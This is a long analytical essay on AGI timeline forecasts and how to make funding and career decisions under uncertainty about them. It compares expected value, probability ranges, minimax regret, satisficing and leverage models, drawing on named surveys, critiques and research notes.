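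Bouchard also has an argument for waiting that doesn't depend on the probability. Nobody knows how AGI will work, so research done now may be useless for it. In ten years, when people understand more, a $1 million grant might teach them more about safety than the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, would today. This is a good reason to save some of the money if AGI is decades away. The argument is much weaker if AGI comes early, because researchers would have little time to invent and scale up a completely different kind of system, so AGI would probably resemble current models. Money saved for 2036 would also come too late if AGI arrived in 2030.

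### What has happened since 2025

In the December 2025 comments, Bouchard listed six developments that would be evidence for early AGI and scored each out of five for importance. One of the two with the top score was AI independently producing new, correct ideas in science, technology or another intellectual field. Bouchard knew of no language model that had produced a notable new idea.

That claim is now out of date, at least in mathematics. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said OpenAI's AI proof of it introduces a completely new construction.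 That makes the proof hard to dismiss as a search through existing literature.

Like Bouchard, many others expected less. A foundation offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving any of these problems by 2040. Even the professional forecaster who challenged Bouchard most on mathematics gave a 60 percent chance that AI would produce proofs good enough for mid-ranking journals within about six to nine years, and AI did so in less than one.

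Some of what Bouchard wrote about programming is also out of date. Bouchard cited a study in which AI assistants made programmers 19 percent less productive. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Bouchard also criticized Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for predicting that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025 and then not admitting the mistake. Anthropic reported in a securities filing, covered by Infobae in October 2026, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's own code contributions in September 2026. Amodei's prediction was a year early even for Anthropic, but it has held up better than Bouchard's broader doubt about AI's usefulness.

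Other claims have held up better. Bouchard wanted to see humanoid robots in profitable new uses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, but this was a proof of concept. Bouchard also noted that most businesses saw no financial benefit from language models. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit.

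Suppose the past year's AI results in mathematics were 100 times as likely if AGI is less than a decade away as they would be otherwise. Someone who put the chance of AGI within a decade at 0.05 percent should then raise that estimate to about 5 percent, and someone who put it at 0.01 percent should raise it to about 1 percent. Bouchard would probably choose a much smaller ratio, having said in advance that success in mathematics might matter only for mathematics, much as AlphaFold transformed the prediction of protein structures and little else. Bouchard said an AI that behaved like a playful, curious toddler or cat would be more convincing. The new evidence therefore makes an estimate below 0.1 percent very hard to defend, but a determined skeptic need not go as high as 10 percent.

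### What researchers meant by "unlikely"

The statistic at the center of the December argument came from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Bouchard took this as a warning sign. The defender of the 10 percent argument thought most of the field could easily still give AGI at least a 10 percent chance.

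The defender reasoned that people who chose "unlikely" when they could have chosen "very unlikely" probably meant more than 10 percent. Another commenter answered that people attach very different percentages to such words. A third said, more carefully, that a majority may have meant more than 10 percent, but the result doesn't show that they did. The combined 76 percent isn't enough to settle this, because it includes both people who might have meant 25 percent and people who might have meant one in a million.

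The sample is also a reason for some caution. AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people, about 20 percent of them students. Academics made up 67 percent, and only 19 percent worked in corporate research, where companies build the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other AI with physical bodies, so the 76 percent could be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* nevertheless presented it as a share of all 475. The article also said the question was about large language models, when it covered all current AI approaches.

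The bigger problem for a decision about timing is that the question covered only whether one method would work and included no date. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* also reported that most respondents thought AI would need a large element of symbolic reasoning, the older approach in which programs follow explicit logical rules. Someone with that view could expect researchers to add the missing element in five years or in fifty. Progress also hasn't depended on scaling alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in what models can do.

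Surveys that do ask for dates are sensitive to wording. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, of AI that could do every *task*. For AI that could do every *occupation*, they gave the same chances by 2037 and 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The wording moved the 10 percent date from four years away to fourteen, but under both wordings the chance within fourteen years is far above 0.1 percent.

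The Decoder reports that 82 percent of respondents to the AAAI survey wanted AGI developed by private companies to be under public control, while 70 percent opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place. Many people who doubted that current methods would lead to AGI must therefore have supported public control as a precaution. Those who opposed a halt may have considered it too burdensome. The threshold formula would predict roughly these choices from people who see a low but real chance of AGI in the near term, though the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

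### Fire insurance and alien probes

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought Bouchard's post asked the wrong question. In his view, whether AGI is imminent matters less than whether the chance is high enough to warrant precautions. He argued that ignoring credible risks to slightly improve the most likely outcome would be disastrous in aviation safety, nuclear safety and insurance. This annoyed Bouchard, who had written about unlikely catastrophes for a decade. Bouchard replied that the complaint in the post was about bad evidence for the probability.

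Chappell's examples show that people routinely pay to guard against dangers much less likely than 10 percent. But an insurer knows roughly how often houses burn down, and the policyholder knows that the insurer will pay. With AGI, people disagree about the probability and about whether the precautions would work. The comparison is a reply to those who would dismiss a 10 percent risk just because it probably won't happen, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 10 percent.

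Bouchard offered an opposing comparison. By Bouchard's account, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb has warned of a 30 to 40 percent chance that alien probes have entered the solar system and threaten humanity. Bouchard argued that if a large enough disaster and a respectable person's estimate are enough to justify action, governments should be paying for defenses against aliens. The defender called the comparison unfair because physics makes an alien invasion very improbable. Bouchard replied that even at the speed of NASA's fastest probe, a civilization could have crossed the galaxy in 200 million years, a short time compared with the age of the Earth.

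Bouchard makes the stronger argument about space travel, but AGI still differs from alien probes. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI, and outsiders can measure their progress. Nobody has comparable evidence about alien probes. The size of a possible disaster can justify spending only if its probability is based on evidence of this kind.

One commenter reached a position that hardly depends on the probability. The commenter first wanted to move money from AI to other causes, but later said that new results had made AGI seem a real and near risk. When Bouchard objected, the commenter conceded that AGI was still quite unlikely within ten years, but wanted stronger safeguards anyway because existing AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation cheaper. Safeguards that prevented enough of that harm to cover their cost would be worth having even if the probability were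 Bouchard's 0.01 percent.

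## Can one plan well without trusting any forecast?

Asking whether a 10 percent chance justifies an action assumes that someone can estimate the chance. In June 2025 the computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the best-known attempt had failed, and that plans relying on forecasts of this quality were "doomed". titotal recommended plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI, and warned against actions that could backfire if the people taking them turned out to be badly wrong.

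### Six curves through the same data

The *AI 2027* forecasters relied partly on METR's measure of an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete with a given reliability. They started from 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability in 2025 and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding of a top engineer much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland estimated that this would require completing tasks that take a person ten years, while his co-forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, estimated six weeks.

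Each forecaster gave about 40 percent probability to a curve on which every doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third takes about 3.6, and an infinite number of doublings takes 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years from any starting point. titotal noted that on this curve even an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. titotal accepted that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a short period, but the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one.

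titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, endorsing none of them. The two fastest reached Jurkovic's bar in mid-2026. METR's own steady exponential reached it in 2031 and Lifland's bar in 2035. On the slowest curve, progress leveled off and AI never reached either.

Later evidence has narrowed the choice of curves. METR estimated a time horizon of just over three hours in spring 2026, so a horizon of six weeks by that summer was almost certainly too fast. The AI proofs of famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 also make an early halt look unlikely. On the three remaining curves, a superhuman coder arrives between mid-2027 and 2035. That range is wide, but much narrower than "within a year or never", and a planner who ignored all forecasts would have missed the change.

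### Rough probabilities and the bet on inaction

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but defended the model as the least bad one available. Correcting the errors titotal and another critic found moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. Those corrections could have changed a decision. In the invented example, the emergency plan (action A) is clearly better than the general monitoring method (action B) at 55 percent, but the two are almost equal at 30.

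Lifland broadly accepted titotal's advice, but thought it hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely each future is. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which would make the chance within ten years 1 percent, too low to justify A. The phrase could also mean giving some weight to the researchers and executives at AI companies who expect AGI soon, which could easily raise the chance above A's threshold of about 5 percent.

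Others in the discussion defended titotal. When Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should use for their decisions, Gregory Lewis replied that anyone relying on models should use a wide set, including some in which progress slows or stalls, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight. This is a sensible way to avoid trusting a single model, but the planner still has to decide how much weight to give each one, and those weights act as probabilities.

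A commenter called JWS thought a bad model could be worse than none. JWS's examples included the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and an influential paper on government debt that people used to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error. JWS suggested using common sense or the best available explanation of the world instead. West answered that intuition is also a kind of model and has no special authority. JWS's examples are good reasons not to treat a formula as more reliable than the evidence behind it, but they don't show that a person choosing a career can avoid assumptions about the future.

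Lifland illustrates this with law school, which has a high initial cost and pays off over a whole career. Enrolling because AGI is too speculative to consider means acting as if it were far away, while avoiding all expensive commitments because the future is uncertain means acting as if it could be near. *The practical value of flawed models* makes the same argument about staying in one's current job, and concludes that inaction is also a bet. Its author did a quick search for people who had changed their lives because of *AI 2027*, found only hedges that seemed reasonable, and thought far more people were doing too little.

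Inaction can still be a good bet. Someone who waits a year to buy a house can usually change course, but a public campaign that discredits its organizers may be impossible to undo. titotal also asked for robust plans, which is different from recommending inaction. The argument works best against someone who treats the default as safe without checking what harm it would do if AGI came soon.

### One probability or a range

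The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Calculating it requires a single probability for each future. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, asked why Lifland wanted to put precise numbers on partly intuitive judgments. DiGiovanni had already asked, in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), whether people should sometimes decline to say that one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely.

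DiGiovanni would represent such a belief with a set of probabilities. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the set. If neither action meets that condition, both are permissible, and the person has no reason based on consequences to prefer either.

A and B have equal expected values when the chance of early AGI is about 29 percent. B is better for someone whose whole range is 10 to 25 percent, and A is better for someone whose range is 35 to 60 percent. Someone with a range of 10 to 60 percent may choose either.

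Ryan Greenblatt thinks the right ideal is to maximize expected value using precise probabilities. In practice, Greenblatt would usually act on a best estimate that already allows for the chance that the model is wrong, and would be more cautious about actions that could do great harm. Part of that caution is for the unilateralist's curse, the danger that when many people can each launch a risky project, the most overoptimistic person will go ahead. Greenblatt doubts that probability ranges are usable, because a range that included every plausible belief would cover nearly everything from 0 to 100 percent and leave anyone who followed it unable to decide.

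DiGiovanni denied that the ranges must be so wide, especially for decisions about nearby goals, and said Greenblatt had misunderstood the rule. The rule treats inaction as one more option to compare with the others, so it doesn't require people to do nothing when they are unsure. In the example, B does better than doing nothing whether AGI comes early or late, so even someone whose range ran from 0 to 100 percent would have to reject inaction, though the rule would not help them choose between A and B.

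DiGiovanni's main argument for ranges is that any single number would be arbitrary. Suppose three models put the chance of early AGI at 55, 10 and 0 percent, and a planner gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The combined chance is 30.5 percent, which slightly favors A. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the first model to the second lowers the combined chance to 26 percent, which favors B. Few people could justify choosing the first set of weights over the second.

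Greenblatt's approach works fairly well in this example, because mistakes near the crossing point lose little. At 26 percent, choosing A instead of B loses only about 0.3 units of expected value. The possible loss is larger when the evidence leaves a wide range open. Choosing A loses 1.65 if the right figure is 10 percent, and choosing B loses 2.6 if it is 60 percent. Someone who must choose under those conditions can use a best estimate, or accept DiGiovanni's verdict and decide on other grounds, such as which project they would do better.

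DiGiovanni's verdict would give Nanda's conclusion some support. Two people with different best guesses could both accept a range of 10 to 60 percent, and then their timelines would give neither of them a reason to prefer A or B. People whose ranges lie on opposite sides of 29 percent would still disagree about which to prefer.

### Testing plans against many futures

Engineers and policy analysts have developed methods for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people can list plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. RAND, a research organization, developed robust decision making, one of the best known of these methods. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for policy problems that don't suit analysis based on a best estimate of the future. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions, look for the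 conditions in which each plan fails, and use those failures to improve the plans.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application to climate policy by Robalino and Lempert. They compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of both. They chose 1,611 plausible sets of values for the uncertain quantities in their model, such as the effect of energy costs on economic growth. They then varied the five quantities that mattered most and compared how far each policy fell short of the best one in each future. Finally, they searched the remaining possibilities for counterexamples.

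Robalino and Lempert still used probabilities. They mapped which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that breaks the standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. The 29 percent crossing point for A and B is a simpler version of this map. To choose between A and B, people only need to judge whether the chance of early AGI is above or below 29 percent, which they may be able to do without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

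Robust decision making often measures plans by their regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the regret of action *c* in state of the world *s* as

max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where *w* is the value of an action in that state and *d* ranges over all the available actions. Regret is thus the amount a person loses by not having chosen the best action for the future that actually arrives. The minimax regret rule finds each action's largest regret across all the futures, and selects the action for which that figure is smallest.

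A planner who follows a satisficing rule looks for a result that is good enough. Under the robust version of the rule, the planner picks the action that meets a chosen standard across the widest range of futures, even if another action would do better in some of them.

Climate researchers have built a large set of models like the one Lewis suggested. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from the published literature, derived candidate policies from them and selected the one with the smallest maximum regret. Within each structure, the researchers used probabilities to average over uncertain quantities. They gave no probabilities to the structures themselves, because experts disagree about which is right. AI forecasters could copy this method, but they have far fewer independent models. METR's trend had only 11 data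 points when titotal wrote.

### Actions A and B under each rule

The table gives net values, after subtracting the one unit of effort that A and B each require.

| Action | Net value if AGI comes soon | Net value if it comes late | Regret if soon | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, emergency plan | 9 | −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B, general monitoring | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
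| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

Minimax regret selects A, even though A is the action that loses money if AGI comes late, because that loss is small compared with the value lost by choosing B if AGI comes soon. If value rose in proportion to effort, a funder could reduce the maximum regret further, to about 1.8 in either future, by putting about 71 percent into A and 29 percent into B.

Other rules that also manage without a probability choose differently.

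| Rule | First choice |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with a 15% chance of early AGI | B |
| Expected value, with a 60% chance | A |
| DiGiovanni's rule, with a range of 10–60% | Either A or B |
| Minimax regret | A |
| Best result in the worst case | B |
| Satisficing, with a net value of at least 1 as the standard | B |
| Satisficing, with a regret of at most 3 as the standard | A |

The two satisficing rules differ only in their standard for "good enough." If the standard is a net value of at least 1, B meets it in both futures and A in only one. If the standard is regret below 3, the results are reversed, and only A meets it in both futures. Researchers who use robust decision making commonly measure regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad argue against defining "good enough" by regret. Someone who asks for a robust plan therefore needs to specify the standard it should meet.

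Under minimax regret, adding a third action can also reverse the ranking of the first two, even if the planner will reject the third. Suppose the third action, such as a ten-year training program, would have a net value of 7 if AGI came late and −1 if it came soon. The largest regrets become 7.5 for A, 6 for B and 10 for the training program, so the rule now selects B instead of A.

The rule also ignores how likely early AGI is. It would select A over B even if Yarrow Bouchard's estimate of less than 0.01 percent were right, and with suitable numbers it would favor government spending on defenses against alien probes. A planner can prevent this by leaving out far-fetched futures, but deciding which ones are far-fetched requires judging their probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* has the same difficulty. It recommends preparing for early AGI as defense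 planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without waiting for agreement on its probability, and limits this approach to scenarios that are both plausible and consequential. It also warns that people can use the danger of underpreparing to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending.

Satisficing can bring probabilities back less visibly. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that saying a plan works in "more" futures requires measuring the size of a group of futures, and that this measure behaves like a probability. Calling a plan robust because it works on five of titotal's six curves treats the curves as equally likely, though titotal expressly said they were not. Adding five more curves on which the plan fails would make it look fragile, even though nothing about AI had changed.

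A partial answer is to test plans against a set of probability estimates, as DiGiovanni does, instead of a set of futures. Exactly one future will happen, but if the evidence doesn't support any precise estimate, none of the estimates in the set is uniquely correct. A measure of how many estimates favor a plan would then not be a probability that the plan is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive people will find this, partly because analysts often describe the probabilities as "unknown", as if correct ones existed.

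They offer a better defense of satisficing by comparing the estimates to voters. Suppose a policy that combines taxes and subsidies is best under 60 percent of the estimates, and taxes alone are best under 40 percent. If analysts add a second, slightly different combination, each combination may be best under only 30 percent, and taxes alone would then come first most often. A satisficing rule instead counts the estimates under which each policy is good enough, so adding a similar policy doesn't lower the first one's count.

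None of the rules in the table ranks doing nothing first, because B has a higher value than doing nothing in both futures. Most of the rules also rank A above doing nothing, but the worst-case rule does not, and expected value does so only when the chance of early AGI is above about 5 percent. titotal's advice is therefore easiest to follow where an option like B exists. *The practical value of flawed models* doubts that such an option always exists in AI governance.

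Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a company's research. It assumes only that a broad range of dates is plausible, including some before 2030. Developers should therefore have "anytime" safety measures they can use whenever needed, while other researchers pursue foundational work that may take many years but could bring greater benefits. A company can accept that it needs both without choosing a forecast. But to decide which should get its next ten researchers, it has to judge how likely early AGI is and how much more those researchers could achieve if AGI did come early.

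## Does safety work do more good if AGI comes soon?

Leverage is the good that a unit of effort does if AGI arrives in a given period. Priorities should depend on leverage as well as probability. A 20 percent chance of early AGI might deserve most of a planner's attention if effort would be very effective in that case, and almost none if no effort would change the outcome.

A planner can combine the two by multiplying each scenario's probability by its leverage. If *p* is the chance that AGI comes soon, and effort does *k* times as much good in that scenario as in the late one, the early scenario's share of the total weight is

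*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

At a 20 percent chance and three times the leverage, this is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43 percent. With one third the leverage instead of three times, it is about 8 percent.

| Chance of early AGI | Weight if early leverage is one third | Weight if leverage is equal | Weight if early leverage is three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 43% |
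| 50% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Someone with a longer timeline can have more reason to work on early AGI than someone with a shorter one. For example, a person who gives early AGI a 20 percent chance and thinks safety work is three times as effective in that case as it would be if AGI came late should give early AGI more weight than a person who gives it a 50 percent chance and thinks the work is a third as effective.

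Leverage also changes the comparison between the emergency plan (A) and the general monitoring method (B), which were equally good at a 29 percent chance of early AGI. If both did three times as much good in the early scenario as the invented values assumed, they would be equally good at about 12 percent, so Ege Erdil, at 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, at over 50 percent, would both choose A. If both did a third as much good in that scenario, they would be equally good at about 56 percent. Erdil would then choose B, while Kokotajlo's choice would depend on whether his "over 50" meant more or less than 56.

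These weights are not budget shares, because the first few projects aimed at a scenario usually do more good than the fiftieth. A scenario with 8 percent of the weight may therefore still deserve some money, which is one reason Toby Ord favors a portfolio.

### Fewer people and more danger

Ryan Greenblatt argued in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* that safety work has high leverage if AGI comes soon. He agreed that people should hold broad timelines, but thought most people, or at least most of the most capable, should still focus on the early part of the range. He gave full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance of happening within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five.

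The leverage needed to give the early scenario half the weight depends on what counts as "early". If it means within two and a half years, the early scenario needs three times the leverage of the late one, but if it means within five years, it needs no extra leverage. Greenblatt's probabilities are also uncertain. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he described raising his chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to just under 30, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". At three times the leverage, that revision raises the early scenario's weight from about 35 to about 55 percent.

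Greenblatt expects safety work to have more leverage if AGI comes soon, partly because few people are working on the problem now and many more probably will be later. Work on early AGI is also easier to target, because less will have changed by the time it arrives. Researchers can study today's models and talk to the companies that will probably build the first AGI. Greenblatt thinks AGI is also more dangerous if it comes early, and that most projects can do more good where the danger is greater. He adds that people think better about close, concrete problems than about remote ones. He also expects work aimed at early AGI to transfer fairly well if AGI comes late.

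*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) had already modelled several of these considerations. It starts with a problem so poorly understood that nobody knows how much work it needs, even to the nearest factor of ten. Each doubling of effort then adds roughly the same chance of success, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the relevant work people will have done by the deadline. A researcher-year added to 1,000 others does ten times as much good as one added to 10,000.

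The model compares a unit of work on AI that comes soon (*S*) with a unit on AI that comes later (*L*):

value of *S* work / value of *L* work = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*).

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, and *r* is the total work that people will do on it before the deadline. *n* allows for nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing today what will help with a distant problem. Ord had discussed nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* as one of several reasons the same work can be worth more at one time than another.

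Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as later AI, their estimates imply that safety work aimed at early AI is worth about three times as much. The answers varied so widely that multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

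A second model gives the opposite result. In this model, work on each problem attracts more work, so raising the total by 1 percent today leaves it 1 percent higher at the deadline, whenever that is. A late deadline no longer makes a contribution less valuable, because the contribution grows along with everyone else's. Its value now depends on how much work people have already done on the problem, since the same contribution is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying that by 0.22 makes work on early AI worth two thirds as much as work on later AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

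The numbers are out of date. In 2015 "soon" meant within 20 years, which covers nearly all the dates that people in AI safety now argue about. But the two models still show that the argument about neglect depends on whether a contribution grows over time. Fixing a flaw in a current model doesn't, and by 2035 it may be a tiny part of what the field has done. If someone trains five researchers who then train others, the effect may be larger the longer AGI takes.

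Recent headcounts suggest how strong the effect of neglect could be. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Its fitted growth rates are 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for policy, governance and advocacy staff. It estimates staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and readers thought the figures for some AI companies were too low.

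If the total amount of safety work ever done grows by 25 percent a year, it will be six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and 56 times as large at the end of 2045. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a unit of direct work is therefore worth six times as much if the deadline is 2027 instead of 2035. With 21 percent growth, it would be worth about 4.6 times as much, and with 30 percent, about eight times. These multiples are larger than a threefold advantage for early AGI, but they apply only to contributions that don't grow. Money invested at 25 percent a year would also grow sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035, which would cancel the sixfold advantage.

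Greenblatt's point about danger also has limits, because greater danger increases leverage only up to a point. Suppose a project improves the odds of avoiding an AI takeover by a tenth. If the risk of takeover is 5 percent, the project reduces it by about 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is 50 percent, the reduction is about 2.4 points. At 95 percent, it is only about 0.5 points, because the odds of avoiding takeover are so low that improving them by a tenth makes little difference. Someone who thinks early AGI would almost certainly end in disaster should therefore expect less leverage there than Greenblatt does. He acknowledged that this reason depends on his views about the size of the risk and about which projects work best.

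### How good would the future be without a takeover?

All these arguments concern how much a project reduces the danger. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill think these arguments leave out an important factor, how much good it does to avert a takeover. Their Forethought research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

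In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds AGI first, and AI then improves very fast through better software. Governments have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreements exist. In the 2035 scenario, the leader is probably still American but could be Chinese, and society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly after it automates its own research.

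Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to help. Takeover impact comes from reducing the risk that AI takes control from humanity. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if humanity keeps control, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, gives the exact formula. With the notation simplified, the gain from an action is

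(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

*P* is the probability of avoiding takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript 0 marks values without the action, and 1 marks values with it. The first term is the takeover impact and the second is the trajectory impact. If an action raised *P* from 0.80 to 0.82 and *K* from 0.25 to 0.27, the first term would be 0.005 and the second about 0.016. The increase in *K* would do about three times as much good as the equal increase in *P*, because reducing takeover risk only helps to the extent that the resulting future is good.

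To estimate how *K* depends on the date, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They each estimated the chances of clearing four hurdles to such a future, given no takeover, and multiplied those chances together. In the table, Taylor's estimate comes first.

| Hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
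| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as reported | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, mainly about people's values, but both rate the 2035 future highest. Taylor rates it 29 percent above the 2027 future and 93 percent above the 2045 future. MacAskill rates it 54 percent above 2027 and 58 percent above 2045. Taylor's 93 percent seems to contain a slip, since the four estimates for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower the advantage to about 75 percent, and 2035 would still come first.

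Taylor's reasoning about the first hurdle explains why the total risk there is lowest for the middle date, 2035. On short timelines the main danger is a coup in the United States. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every rival, at 85 percent, and the chance of a coup in that case at 22 percent, which adds about 19 percentage points of risk. By 2035 this falls to 5.5 points, because AI improves more slowly and the world is better prepared. But the chance that China gains such an advantage rises from 10 percent in 2027 to 30 percent in 2035 and 50 percent in 2045. Taylor thinks a Chinese advantage would lead to an extreme concentration of power about half the time, so it adds 5 points of risk in 2027, 15 in 2035 and 25 in 2045.

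The result is sensitive to that judgment about China. If Chinese dominance led to extreme concentration only a quarter of the time, the total risk would be about 21 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2035 and 15 percent in 2045. The late scenario would then do nearly as well as the middle one on this hurdle. MacAskill also expects Chinese dominance to make good values less likely to prevail, so this disputed assumption affects more than one row of the table.

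Even if the estimates are right, they don't reduce the relative value of early work very much. If a researcher could cut takeover risk three times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, the early work would still be worth about 2 to 2.3 times as much after dividing by 1.54 or 1.29. The better future on medium timelines would outweigh the early work's advantage in risk reduction only if that advantage were small.

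The size of that advantage depends on who is acting, and Taylor and MacAskill didn't quantify it. Longer timelines give the safety community time to grow, and Forethought puts the past growth of effective altruism at 10 to 25 percent a year. Longer timelines also give governments and other funders time to notice the problem, which leaves less for the community to do. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once could reduce risk enough on short timelines to justify focusing on that scenario.

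Taylor and MacAskill reach a different conclusion for funders. They think money for preventing takeover has the most leverage in scenarios closer to 2035. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety before the end of 2027, because new organizations take time to start and new researchers take time to train. If there is more time, and AI improves more slowly once it automates research, a funder might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers and have them all work on safety.

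They tentatively think trajectory impact is greater if AGI arrives in 2045. They expect humanity to be more likely to avoid takeover on longer timelines, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. On the other hand, current AI may be unusually safe because models trained on human writing learn a lot about human values, and a later kind of AI might not.

They are unsure whether people could improve the future more on long timelines or on short ones. People would know more by 2045, but the safety community would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. This uncertainty makes the recommendation fragile. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70 percent on short timelines and 90 percent on long ones, the same improvement would be worth 29 percent more on long timelines. Losing 22 percent of the possible improvement on long timelines, perhaps because a government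 ran the leading project and had no interest in outside advice, would cancel that advantage.

Taylor and MacAskill say they have little confidence in any of this. They call the work a rough research note, describe some of Taylor's numbers as "illegible guesses", and say the short timeline could easily have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They first expected the longest timelines to look best but changed their minds, largely because of China. They still maintain that anyone comparing timelines should consider both how much the risk of takeover can fall and how much the future would be worth without one.

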